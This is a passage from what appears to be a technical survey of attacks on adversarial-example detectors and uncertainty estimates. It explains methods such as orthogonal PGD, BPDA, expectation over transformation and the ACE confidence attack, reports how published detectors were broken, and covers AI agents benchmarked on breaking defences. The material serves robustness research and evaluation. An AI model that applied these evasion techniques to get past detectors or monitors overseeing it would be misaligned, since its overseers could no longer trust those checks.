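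Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call the general problem "perturbation waste": the attack spends its budget on pushing one condition far past what it needs while the other remains unmet. They point out that λ has to suit both the start and the end of the search, and that in the worst case no single value does. Their first remedy is to drop λ and work on one condition at a time. At each step, the attacker follows

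- the gradient of ℓ, if the label isn't yet t
- the gradient of s, if it is

In the example, with steps of 0.1, the attacker takes 31 steps to the right to cross the boundary and then five more toward the mean of B. The search ends after a total move of 3.6 at (0.6, 0), where the detector doesn't flag the input.

In a real network, this can turn into a tug of war, because the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions and each step on one condition undoes the last step on the other. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore also propose an orthogonal version, which removes from each gradient the part that lies along the other. When the attack is working on the label, for instance, it follows

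∇ℓ − ( (∇ℓ · ∇s) / ‖∇s‖² ) ∇s

A small step in this direction improves ℓ and leaves s almost unchanged. An image has thousands of pixels, so there are usually plenty of such directions.

In the plane, every route from one accepted disc to the other crosses ground that the detector flags, so an attack that never raises the detector's score can't get across. It would circle the mean of A. The one-at-a-time version can cross, because the attacker never submits the intermediate points and it doesn't matter whether the detector would flag them. Neither version was better in every experiment, so a tester should run both. At ε = 0.01 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the one-at-a-time version beat a detector based on the network's inner layers on 83% of images, and the orthogonal version beat it on 37%. Against a different detector, at a false alarm rate of 50%, the orthogonal version succeeded on 93%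 and the one-at-a-time version on 50.5%.

An attack can also fail because its loss is wrong, and a better optimiser cannot fix that. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence with one detector per class, in which an input passes if the detector for the predicted class accepts it. The original evaluation used an attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised whichever wrong-class detector scored highest. But that detector might belong to a class other than the predicted one, in which case raising its score does not help the input pass. Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed a target class t, pushed the classifier to predict t by a small margin, and then raised the score of detector t alone. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the share of images on which the defence withstood the attack fell from 30% to 11%. They call a loss consistent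 if a better value always means a stronger attack, and they found inconsistent losses in several of the 13 defences.

### Random detectors

A detector based on Monte Carlo dropout gives a slightly different score each time it sees the same input. A gradient from one run describes only the version of the network that happened to be drawn for that run, and the next draw may call for a different change. The standard answer is to average the gradient over several draws r₁, …, rₙ at every step:

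∇s(x) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇s(x; rᵢ)

The method is called expectation over transformation because researchers first used it for random changes to the input, such as rotation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that ten draws per step were enough to attack a classifier that randomly switches off some of its internal values. Its accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, accuracy stayed below 10%. Attacking a deep ensemble doesn't require this method because the ensemble's members don't change between runs. The attacker can compute the gradient of their average directly, which for five members takes about five times as much computation as for a single model.

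The attack has to average gradients within each step. Tramèr and colleagues criticise a defence paper that instead ran many separate attacks, each on a noisy gradient, and averaged the resulting images, because an average of failed attacks is unlikely to succeed. Against another defence, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, an attack with one draw per step left the classifier with 35% accuracy, and one that averaged 40 draws per step left it with 15%. Averaging is not enough if the attack's objective is poor. The noise-based detector described above had survived a PGD attack that averaged over the noise, because the attack still produced abnormally confident answers. When Tramèr and colleagues combined averaging with logit matching, the detection rate fell to zero.

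An attacker can also exploit randomness by simply submitting the same input again. One randomised classifier in the study got unaltered test images wrong 5% to 10% of the time because of its randomness alone. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of evading detection, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The joint evasion rate for a random detector therefore has to be reported with the number of attempts, and the system's designers need to know whether anything stops an attacker from retrying.

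### Steps without gradients

Some detectors contain a step that gives the attacker no useful gradient. Rounding is the simplest case. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. JPEG compression and counting have the same effect.

Athalye and colleagues get around this with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real system forward, rounding included, to get the true output. To compute the gradient on the backward pass, the attacker replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For rounding, JPEG compression and many filters that clean up an image, the output is close to the input, so the substitute can be the identity function, which passes the gradient through unchanged.

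The real step has to stay in the forward pass. If the attacker uses the stand-in in both directions, the attack targets a system nobody has deployed. Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective in one case and completely ineffective in another. Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors matter less over many steps. One defence they broke encodes each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, like the level in a thermometer. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. An earlier attack designed for this encoding left the classifier with 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031. BPDA, using a smooth ramp in place of each jump, reduced that to 0%.

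Bryniarski and colleagues applied the idea to a detector that counts how often particular differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another. They wrote a smooth version of the counting step, trained a second detector on its output, and used the second detector's gradients to attack the first.

BPDA works only when a close smooth stand-in exists, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against using it on arbitrary functions. One of their examples is a detector that accepts an image only if the network's output barely changes when noise is added and a short attack on the image succeeds within a set number of steps. The second test catches images that are suspiciously far from any class boundary, but its result is a count of steps, which has no natural smooth version. The detector's developers attacked it with a sum of four loss terms, two of which needed BPDA, and mostly failed.

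Tramèr and colleagues did without the detector's gradient. They made one very confident adversarial image x′ with ordinary PGD and then searched the straight line between it and the original:

x_a = a · x′ + (1 − a) · x, for a between 0 and 1

The binary search moved back toward the original image when a point on the line was stable under noise but too far from the boundary, and away from the original when the point was close enough but unstable. This reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the images. In the two-dimensional example, the corresponding line runs from one mean to the other, and the accepted wrong answers begin at a = 3.552/6, or about 0.59.

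Even when gradients exist, they can be misleading. One classifier in the study keeps only the largest values in each layer, so tiny changes to the image make its output jump, and each gradient is accurate only within a tiny region. Averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image smoothed out these jumps and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

Fitting an attack to a defence takes skill, but it can now be partly automated, although Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". In *AutoAdvExBench*, agents receive a defence's paper and code and have to produce images that defeat it. In the version published at a 2025 conference, the best combination of agents broke 37% of defences in their original research code and 87% of those that teachers had rewritten as exercises. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in messy code rather than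 in the attack itself.

### When no evading input exists

The attack fails when no point within the budget is both misclassified and unflagged. In the example, an attack starting from (−3, 0) fails whenever the budget is below 3.552. Below 3.0, the classifier labels every point within reach correctly, so the detector adds nothing. In the narrow range between 3.0 and 3.552, the attacker can force a wrong label, but the detector flags every misclassified point within reach.

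The developer can widen the band by accepting more false alarms. The smallest evading change for this starting point is 6 − r as long as r is below 3:

| False alarm rate | Flagging distance r | Smallest evading change | Increase over 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.035 | 3.000 | 0% |
| 5% | 2.448 | 3.552 | 18% |
| 20% | 1.794 | 4.206 | 40% |
| 50% | 1.177 | 4.823 | 61% |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the two accepted discs overlap, and even the oblivious attacker at the boundary evades the detector. At 50%, the detector rejects half of all ordinary inputs and still doesn't double the distance the attacker must move an input. No threshold can raise that distance above 6, the distance to the mean of B, unless the detector rejects the most typical member of class B. Increasing the distance between the classes relative to their spread would help much more.

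A proof can sometimes rule out any change of bounded size that would fool both a model and its detector. *KoALA* (2025) derives a label from an image's feature vector in two different ways and flags the image if the labels disagree. Under four assumptions, and for images that satisfy a particular inequality, the paper proves that no change of bounded size can make the two methods agree on a wrong label. The bound applies to changes in the feature vector, so using it against an attacker who edits pixels also requires a limit on how far those edits can move the features.

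Without a proof, the only evidence that no stronger attack exists is that the tester failed to find one. In one version of the defence with one detector per class, the detectors themselves choose the label. Tramèr and colleagues' best attack on that version cut its robust accuracy from 55% to 37% at a false alarm rate of 5%. Doubling the number of steps and restarting ten times lowered it by only about another percentage point. The team thought a much stronger attack was unlikely, partly because the defence was simple and showed no sign of misleading gradients, but acknowledged that without a certificate this remained an empirical judgement.

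## Results for adversarial-example detectors

Since 2017, researchers have tested many published detectors with adaptive attacks, and nearly all have turned out much weaker than their developers reported. Several groups had started building detectors after repeated failures to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly. Detecting and rejecting such inputs looked easier, although a later proof, covered below, shows that in principle it is not much easier. Carlini and Wagner attacked all ten detectors described in the first seven papers to propose them.

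### Ten detectors in 2017

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their published results even against an oblivious attack, partly because some developers had tested only on quicker, weaker attacks. All ten failed against a full-knowledge attack. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two made a real difference only on simple data.

"Harder" here means that an attack needs more distortion. The study reports the average L2 size of the smallest change that works, rather than a joint evasion rate at a fixed distortion limit. If a detector has no effect, the distortion is the same as on the undefended network. The tests used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

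| Detector | Data | Result of the oblivious attack | Mean distortion without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacks | MNIST | 98.5% caught | 2.05, 2.26 |
| Separate network trained on attacks | MNIST | 98% caught | 2.05, 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, 28% false alarms | 0.169, 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | Effective | 2.05, 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05, 3.68 |
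| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% caught | About five times higher, at 1.1 |
| Blurring the image first | MNIST | 80% no longer misclassified | No increase |

The detector in the first row, the retrained classifier from the earlier transfer test, caught 98.5% of the oblivious attacks and gave the right label to half of the rest, so fewer than 1% of attacked images caused an unflagged error. But an attack that targeted the retrained network itself succeeded every time, with only 10% more distortion. On CIFAR-10, detectors of this kind did poorly even against the oblivious attack, flagging 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of attacks.

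The inner-layer detector had caught 99% of simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner found it hard to train, and their best version caught 81% of their oblivious attacks, with far too many false alarms for most uses. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could defeat it completely, using 34% more distortion but still producing images that looked identical to the originals. Detectors built from a second neural network were the least effective group in the study. This didn't surprise Carlini and Wagner, since an attack that can fool one network can plausibly fool two.

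### Results that held only for digits

Some detectors worked because of a quirk of MNIST, whose images have border pixels that are almost always zero. One detector used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the data. The last patterns consist mainly of border pixels. Ordinary attacks change these pixels slightly, which gives the last patterns unusual weight, and the detector detected this. An attacker can evade it by not changing the weights on those patterns. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border, although it had looked like a general property of adversarial examples.

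Kernel density detection, which flags inputs in sparse regions of the training data, was one of the better methods on MNIST. It raised the distortion of adversarial images to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. This protection did not carry over to CIFAR-10, where the detector was useless even against an attacker who ignored it. In 80% of cases the adversarial image was in a denser region than the original, so the detector rated it as more normal.

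### The dropout detector

The dropout detector did best overall, and it also shows how easily an adaptive test can mislead. It measures how much the outputs of L Monte Carlo dropout runs disagree:

U(x) = (1/L) Σᵣ ‖p⁽ʳ⁾(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σᵣ p⁽ʳ⁾(x)‖²

Here p⁽ʳ⁾(x) is the list of class probabilities from run r, and the double bars are the L2 norm. U is the variance of each class's probability across the runs, summed over the classes. It is zero when all runs agree exactly. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and, in one test, a threshold of 0.02. Suppose 29 runs are certain that an image shows a cat and one is certain that it shows a dog. Then

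U = 1 − (29/30)² − (1/30)² ≈ 0.064

and the detector flags the image. A single confident dissenter is enough, so an attacker has to win almost every run.

The detector caught 95% of the images produced by the oblivious attack on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then tried the combined classifier from the previous section, with U(x) − τ in place of the detector's logit. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks.

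The attack struggled because of the mismatch of scale mentioned earlier. U depends on probabilities, while the rest of the objective depends on logits. In a two-class network, widening the gap between the logits by 0.1 changes the probability by about 0.025 when the classes are level, but by only about 0.000005 when the gap is already 10. The detector's contribution to the gradient can therefore vary by a factor of thousands during one search. The attack uses a single constant to weigh success against distortion, and no value suits the whole range. Gradient descent therefore rarely found the evading images, although they existed.

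The second objective left U out. The attacker fixed K copies of the network, each with its own dropout pattern, and added up the usual logit losses:

ℓ′(x′) = Σₖ ℓₖ(x′)

This loss is low only when the copies all predict the attacker's target class. With enough copies, new random runs will very probably predict it too, so U is small even though the attack never computes it. The new attack evaded the detector 98% of the time.

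Both tests used the same detector and gave the attacker the same knowledge, and only the loss function changed. A developer who stopped after the first attempt could have truthfully reported that the detector caught 60% of adaptive attacks. Dropout still forced the attacker to make larger changes, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. But even at five times the usual distortion, the changes to CIFAR-10 images were invisible. Requiring extra distortion helps the defender only if something else in the system limits the attacker to smaller changes.

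### Detectors that had passed adaptive tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether these tests were good enough, they chose 13 defences accepted at leading machine learning conferences, ten of which had included some adaptive evaluation. All 13 did worse than claimed. The team reported every defence it had initially selected, so it did not leave out any that held up. It also sent its results to the developers, and 12 of the 13 groups replied and confirmed them.

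Five of the 13 defenses include a detector. Two of these check whether the network's output is stable under random noise, and the attacks described in the previous section reduced the detection rate of both to zero. The paper that introduced one of them had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

A third detector flags images whose class probabilities look unusual. It is part of a classifier that combines three networks and four scoring terms. Standard attacks had failed against this system, apparently because the full score was hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms mattered much. An attack on that term alone got past the detector 80% of the time on MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10, without trying to evade it. Matching the features of an ordinary image from another class raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 100%.

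The fourth protects speech recognition. It transcribes the first part of a recording on its own and checks that the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. The developers had tried three adaptive attacks, one of them close to the right idea. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because these attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion. A working attack should always succeed without that limit, since the attacker can drown out the original speech.

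The new attack pushed the full recording toward a chosen sentence and the partial recording toward the beginning of that sentence. Pushing the partial recording toward the system's current transcript instead would make the two goals conflict, because that transcript keeps changing during the search. The new attack fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. Its median distortion was 46 on a scale of 65,536 sound levels, compared with 41 when there was no detector.

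Only the fifth defence, which has one detector per class, kept a meaningful part of its robustness. But the team points out that adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacked images, does better without any detector.

All 13 of these defences failed, which shows that an adaptive test by a detector's own developers, even one that passed peer review, is weak evidence that the detector works. The 13 were not a random sample of the defences in use, so their failures do not establish a failure rate.

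### Combining weak detectors

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three of the ten detectors above, and a full-knowledge attack still succeeded. The reason for combining detectors is that three independent ones that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1%. The paper used the separate network trained on attacks, the inner-layer network and kernel density, and flagged a CIFAR-10 image if any of the three did. This raised the attack's average distortion only from 0.11 on the undefended network to 0.18, which is still invisible.

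The misses were far from independent. The team built attacks against one detector at a time and counted how often they also got past the others:

| Attack built against | Passes separate network | Passes inner-layer network | Passes kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Of the images built to evade the inner-layer network, 51% passed the separate network and 92% passed kernel density. At least 43% must therefore have passed both and so evaded all three detectors, even though the attacker had considered only one.

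Detectors designed to complement each other did little better. Feature squeezing classifies three versions of an image: the original, one with fewer colour levels, and one with neighbouring pixels smoothed together. It flags the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. Reducing the colours should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few. He et al. evaded the combination on every image in a random sample of 100 per dataset. On MNIST the average distortion was 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone and 1.38 with no defence. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.601, and the probabilities differed less for the attacked images than for the originals, so the detector rated the attacked images as less suspicious.

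Their CIFAR-10 attack on colour reduction alone had needed a distortion of 0.945, more than their attack on the combined system. This is odd, because an image that evades the combination will almost always fool the colour-reduced version as well. The attack on colour reduction alone was probably not very good, in which case 0.945 overstates how much protection colour reduction gives.

Combining detectors also adds false alarms. One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested chained simple classifiers, one per inner layer, and accepted an image only if every classifier did. Its developers had reported that the first stage caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. When Carlini and Wagner trained it on their stronger attack, the full chain flagged 92% of ordinary MNIST images and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

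### New detectors in 2026

*AutoAdvExBench* counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective by early 2025. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken, and finds no current defence that is satisfactory in scalability, guarantees and practical robustness together. A 2025 study found the same pattern in language-model safeguards. Some recent detector papers, however, attack their own detectors more seriously and report the failures.

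Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and add a second network, the verifier. It starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on attacks designed to fool both networks. The system flags an input when the verifier gives a low probability to the class that the classifier chose. With false alarms at just over 5%, these shares of successful attacks on the classifier also got past the verifier:

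| Dataset | L∞ budget of 8/255 | L2 budget of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51% | 38% |

Four older detectors, each under an L∞ attack on its own score, let through 97% to 100% of attacks, so the verifier is a clear improvement. It still misses more than half of the attacks it was trained to resist, which is hard to infer from its respectable AUROC of 79% on CIFAR-10. The benefit comes almost entirely from training on adaptive attacks. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, removing that training raised the share of attacks that got through from 54% to 99.8%.

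The L2 results are mostly worse because the verifier trained only on L∞ attacks, and perhaps also because the L2 budget is large. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.7, so a budget of 3.0 allows considerably larger changes. For an STL-10 image at its full 96 × 96 pixels, the same change has an L2 size of about 5.2, so 3.0 is the tighter limit. This may partly explain why the verifier did so much better on STL-10.

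Even the L∞ figures could overstate robustness. Each attack was tested with one wrong class chosen in advance as its target, while a real attacker could try every wrong class and keep whichever worked. The paper's three L∞ attacks gave nearly identical results, but all three finish with a version of projected gradient descent, so their agreement is weak evidence that no better attack exists.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of inputs instead of a single one. It compares recent queries with a clean reference set on two measures, how widely their features spread and how those features vary when the system adds random noise to each image. A permutation test sets the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the two sets together and measuring how large a difference arises by chance. This keeps the false alarm rate at 5% for clean batches from the same source as the reference set.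 Carlini and Wagner found that an earlier batch detector did not detect an attack when given 100 attacked digits or even 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images.

USAD did far better. It detected every batch of ten under an ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255. Zhou and colleagues then changed the attack to also reduce the measured difference from clean data. Detection fell to 82% for batches of ten but stayed at 99.8% for batches of 20. With ten queries, detection using the spread measure alone dropped from 100% to 19%, and detection using the noise measure dropped from 49% to 39%.

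The combination holds up much better than either part, which is surprising. The two measures may be hard to satisfy at once. But the attack on the combination also has a more complicated objective, and the dropout case shows that a poor objective can make a weak detector look strong. An attack by an independent team would help settle this.

A more basic limitation is that an attacker may need only one success. USAD's best results are for batches made up entirely of attacked images. When 80% of the images in each batch of 50 were clean, it detected only 35% of the batches, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. One hostile image among 49 ordinary ones would probably go unnoticed. USAD could therefore justify some detection credit against an attacker who has to send many hostile inputs close together, but very little against one who needs a single error. The test also reacts to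 harmless changes in the data, such as a new camera, if they alter the same features.

### Automated attacks

AI agents can now build some of these attacks without an expert. The first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, tested agents on 51 defence implementations from real research code and counted an attack as a success if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The best single agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke only 11 of them.

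The benchmark divides the work into four steps, and most failures came in the first two. The agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form and obtained usable gradients for 22. It made a simple one-step attack work on 13 and a full iterative attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

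Old libraries and messy code are ordinary software problems, which current AI systems handle much better than earlier ones, so the published success rates are probably well below what current systems could achieve. Getting past steps that block gradients still requires some understanding of the defence. In several failed runs, the agent had a gradient that didn't help the attack and never worked out why. A developer can use the same agents to look for weaknesses before release, but an agent's failure to break a detector is no better evidence of safety than a human tester's failure. An assessor shouldn't grant credit on the assumption that an adaptive attack needs a rare expert.

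## Results for uncertainty estimates

To evade the detectors in the previous section, an attacker has to produce a wrong label and hide it. Uncertainty estimates are vulnerable to a simpler attack that corrupts the model's confidence without changing any labels.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of attack. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty estimate so that wrong answers look reliable. An underconfidence attack raises it so that people waste time checking good answers or start to ignore the system. In one of their examples, police use software to count the people in a crowd. The software may undercount in bad light, which is more dangerous if an attacker has also lowered its uncertainty estimate.

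### The risk-coverage curve

A system with an uncertainty estimate can answer only the inputs it is most confident about and pass the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. For one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the error rate is about 5% when it answers everything and 0.5% when it answers the most confident 80%.

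The area under this curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Suppose a network makes five predictions and only the fourth most confident is wrong. As coverage grows from one input to five, the selective risk is 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 1/5, which averages 0.09. If the wrong prediction were the most confident one, accuracy would still be 80%, but the risks would be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which averages 0.46.

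### The ACE attack

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack that makes this area as large as possible. They call it ACE, for "attack on confidence estimation". Let κ(x) be the network's confidence in the label it predicts for x. The attack computes the gradient of κ once and takes a single step:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇κ(x)), if the prediction is right
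x′ = x + ε · sign(∇κ(x)), if the prediction is wrong

The first line lowers confidence in a right answer, and the second raises confidence in a wrong one. If the step changes the label, the attack halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If no step keeps the label, the attack leaves the image unchanged.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. ResNet50, a standard classifier, was 76.01% accurate both before and after the attack. The table gives ResNet50's area under the curve, multiplied by 1,000 as is usual. The three reference values follow from the error rate, e = 0.2399. A random order gives e, the best possible order gives e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e), and the worst gives e(1 − ln e).

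| How the confidence score ranks ResNet50's predictions | Area × 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Best possible order | 31 |
| Softmax score, no attack | 69.9 |
| Random order | 240 |
| ACE built on substitute networks, ε = 0.005 | 436.9 |
| ACE with full knowledge, ε = 0.005 | 555.4 |
| Worst possible order | 582 |

With full knowledge, the attack almost completely reversed the ranking. It did the same to EfficientNetB0, a smaller network, raising the area from 69.1 to 553.3 out of a worst possible 558. A user who accepted only the most confident 20% of that network's predictions would have received almost only errors.

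The substitute attack in the table used ten other ResNet50 networks and needed only the predicted labels from the network under attack. The same substitutes did less damage at ε = 0.005 against four networks with different designs. The areas rose to between 185 and 237, slightly better than a random order would give. At ε = 0.05, the areas for all four networks were worse than random.

ACE also defeated SelectiveNet, a network trained to choose which inputs to answer. A CIFAR-10 version answered 77.8% of images and got 0.67% of those wrong. Under attack at ε = 0.005, the error rate among its answers rose to 8.29%. This means the network answered nearly every image it gets wrong, since it errs on 6.46% of all images and answering all of those would give a rate of 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%.

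An attack of this kind creates no new errors, which limits the harm it can do. In the earlier example, the classifier erred on 2% of inputs, but only 0.2% of inputs caused a silent failure. An attack that hides every error would raise the silent failure rate to 2%. This would eliminate the detection credit, but it would still be far less severe than an attack that can also force wrong labels.

The attacker must also know which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that a more accurate model's predictions could be used in place of the true labels, and that some attackers won't need the labels. For example, someone who wants to ruin a lender could raise the model's confidence in recommendations to grant loans and lower its confidence in recommendations to refuse them.

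### Ensembles, dropout and adversarial training

Methods that combine several predictions resist ACE somewhat better than a single network does, but mostly when the changes are tiny. The table gives the area under the curve, times 1,000, for an attacker with full knowledge.

| System | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, single network | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 |
| ResNet50, ensemble of 3 | 65.3 | 176.9 | 533.4 |
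| ResNet50, ensemble of 10 | 63.0 | 133.7 | 510.5 |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 89.7 | 377.3 | 624.8 |
| MobileNetV2, 30 dropout runs | 94.7 | 343.2 | 622.9 |
| EfficientNetB0, ordinary training | 69.1 | 291.5 | 553.3 |
| EfficientNetB0, adversarial training | 73.4 | 144.7 | 569.9 |

At ε = 0.0005, the ensemble of ten still ranks its predictions usefully, since a random order would give about 222. At ε = 0.005, its advantage is almost gone. The smaller budget matters little for ordinary image files, which store colour values in steps of 1/255 (about 0.0039), so rounding would erase a change of 0.0005 when the attacker saved the file. Rounding would also weaken the attack at ε = 0.005, because its average step on ResNet50 was only 0.0022 after the halvings.

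Dropout makes almost no difference against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but it helps slightly against an attack built on substitute models. For MobileNetV2 at ε = 0.005, the substitute-based attack raised the area to 212.6 with 30 dropout runs and to 236.9 without dropout.

Attacking the plain softmax score, with dropout switched off, usually damaged the dropout uncertainty estimate more than attacking the estimate directly. In one test, the system measured uncertainty as the variance of the class probabilities across ten dropout runs. Attacking this variance raised MobileNetV2's area to 453.2, while attacking the softmax score raised it to 624.3. When the system used entropy instead of variance, the softmax attack did more damage in three of four comparisons at this budget. Similarly, the attack that beat the 2017 dropout detector left the detector's variance score out of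 its objective. A tester who attacks only the score that a system reports can therefore easily overestimate the system's robustness.

In the last two rows of the table, adversarial training cut the damage by about two thirds at the smaller budget and gave no protection at the larger one. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that such training focuses on examples that cross the class boundary, while ACE makes smaller changes that do not cross it. Their test is weak evidence about adversarial training in general because it used a single network trained with AdvProp, a method that aims mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images.

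*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes two defences against attacks on uncertainty estimates. The first trains the network on inputs altered to make its confidence as misleading as possible. The second adjusts the scores afterwards, moving low ones into a higher range. An adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order can't repair a ranking that the attack has reversed.

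### Bayesian models

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. It predicts by averaging over many draws of the weights. Dropout and ensembles approximate this with less computation.

Ledda and colleagues explain why these models are easier to attack when the label can stay the same. In the earlier example, 29 of 30 dropout runs give "cat" a probability of 1 and one gives "dog" a probability of 1, so the variance is 0.064. To reduce the variance to zero, an attack that changes the label to "dog" has to switch the other 29 runs, and the variance rises to 0.5 when the runs are evenly split before it falls again. An attack that keeps the label has to switch only one run. Their "stabilizing attack" does this by raising the average probability of whichever class is already the most likely. Ledda and colleagues found that attacks that kept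 the label manipulated uncertainty more effectively than attacks that also changed it.

They expect a method called DUQ to be weaker still. DUQ runs the network once and measures the distance from the input's features to the nearest of several learned class centres. That distance determines both the label and the uncertainty, so moving the features toward another class's centre to change the label also makes the network more certain of that class.

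Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attacked a Bayesian network for handwritten digits. Before the attack, its entropy was low for digits and higher for unfamiliar images of letters. They changed each image by at most 0.5 in L2 norm, raising the entropy of the digits and lowering that of the letters, which made entropy nearly useless for telling the two apart. Making digits look unfamiliar was easier than making letters look familiar.

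The same methods work on numerical predictions. A small Bayesian network predicted wine quality from chemical measurements, and for one wine it put the probability of a quality score above 7.5 at almost zero. Changing the measurements by 0.7 in L2 norm raised that probability to over 0.9. An attacker who did not know the network's design, or had only a third of its training data, could build the attack on a substitute model and still shift the whole predicted distribution about as effectively as one with full knowledge. The attack was much weaker when the attacker knew only the seven least informative of the eleven measurements.

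Arce and colleagues also describe a model that is hard to attack, Bayesian linear regression. Its predicted variance is the noise variance plus a term that depends on where the input lies relative to the training data. With plenty of data this term is tiny, so the attacker can hardly change the total. When they trained on only ten points, the attacker could raise the variance, but mostly by moving the input away from the data, where more uncertainty is justified. The formula guarantees this behaviour for the linear model, but a deep network has no comparable formula to prevent an unfamiliar input from getting a low estimate.

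### Evidential models

Evidential models, also called Dirichlet-based models, estimate uncertainty in a single run. For each class k, the network outputs a positive number αₖ that works roughly like a count of the evidence for that class. The predicted probability is

p̄ₖ = αₖ / α₀, where α₀ = Σₖ αₖ

and a small total α₀ signals that the network has little to go on. Outputs of (2, 2) and (200, 200) both give each class a probability of 50%. The first pair expresses ignorance, and the second a well-supported tie.

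This extra information did not protect the four evidential models that Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. Ordinary PGD attacks, which aimed only to change the label, tended to produce images that the models classified with about as much certainty as the originals. One network correctly classified an image of a frog, then classified slightly altered versions as a deer or a bird with at least as much certainty. Images with larger changes were also hard to detect, although they should have looked less like the training data.

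Kopetzki and colleagues also measured how well certainty identified correct predictions, using the area under the precision-recall curve. For PostNet, one of the four models, the area fell from 98.7% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 56.2% at an L2 budget of 0.2 and 0.3% at a budget of 4. The last figure exaggerates the failure of the certainty score, because the chance level on this measure is the share of predictions that are correct, and a strong attack leaves almost none. They then attacked the uncertainty itself and made the models confident about unfamiliar data and unsure about familiar data.

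### Vision-language models

Large models trained on images and text have the same weakness. CLIP, a widely used example, classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP on 16 datasets, changing each colour value by at most 1/255. They used PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. AutoAttack reduced CLIP's average accuracy from 64.45% to 0.51%. All three attacks also lowered the entropy of its predictions on most of the datasets, so a detector based on entropy would tend to rate the attacked images as safer than the originals.

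The entropy probably fell because these attacks kept perturbing the input after the label had changed, although none was designed to lower entropy. In the earlier two-dimensional example, PGD with a large budget moved the point well past the boundary, to where it looked like an ordinary member of the wrong class.

### When uncertainty rises under attack

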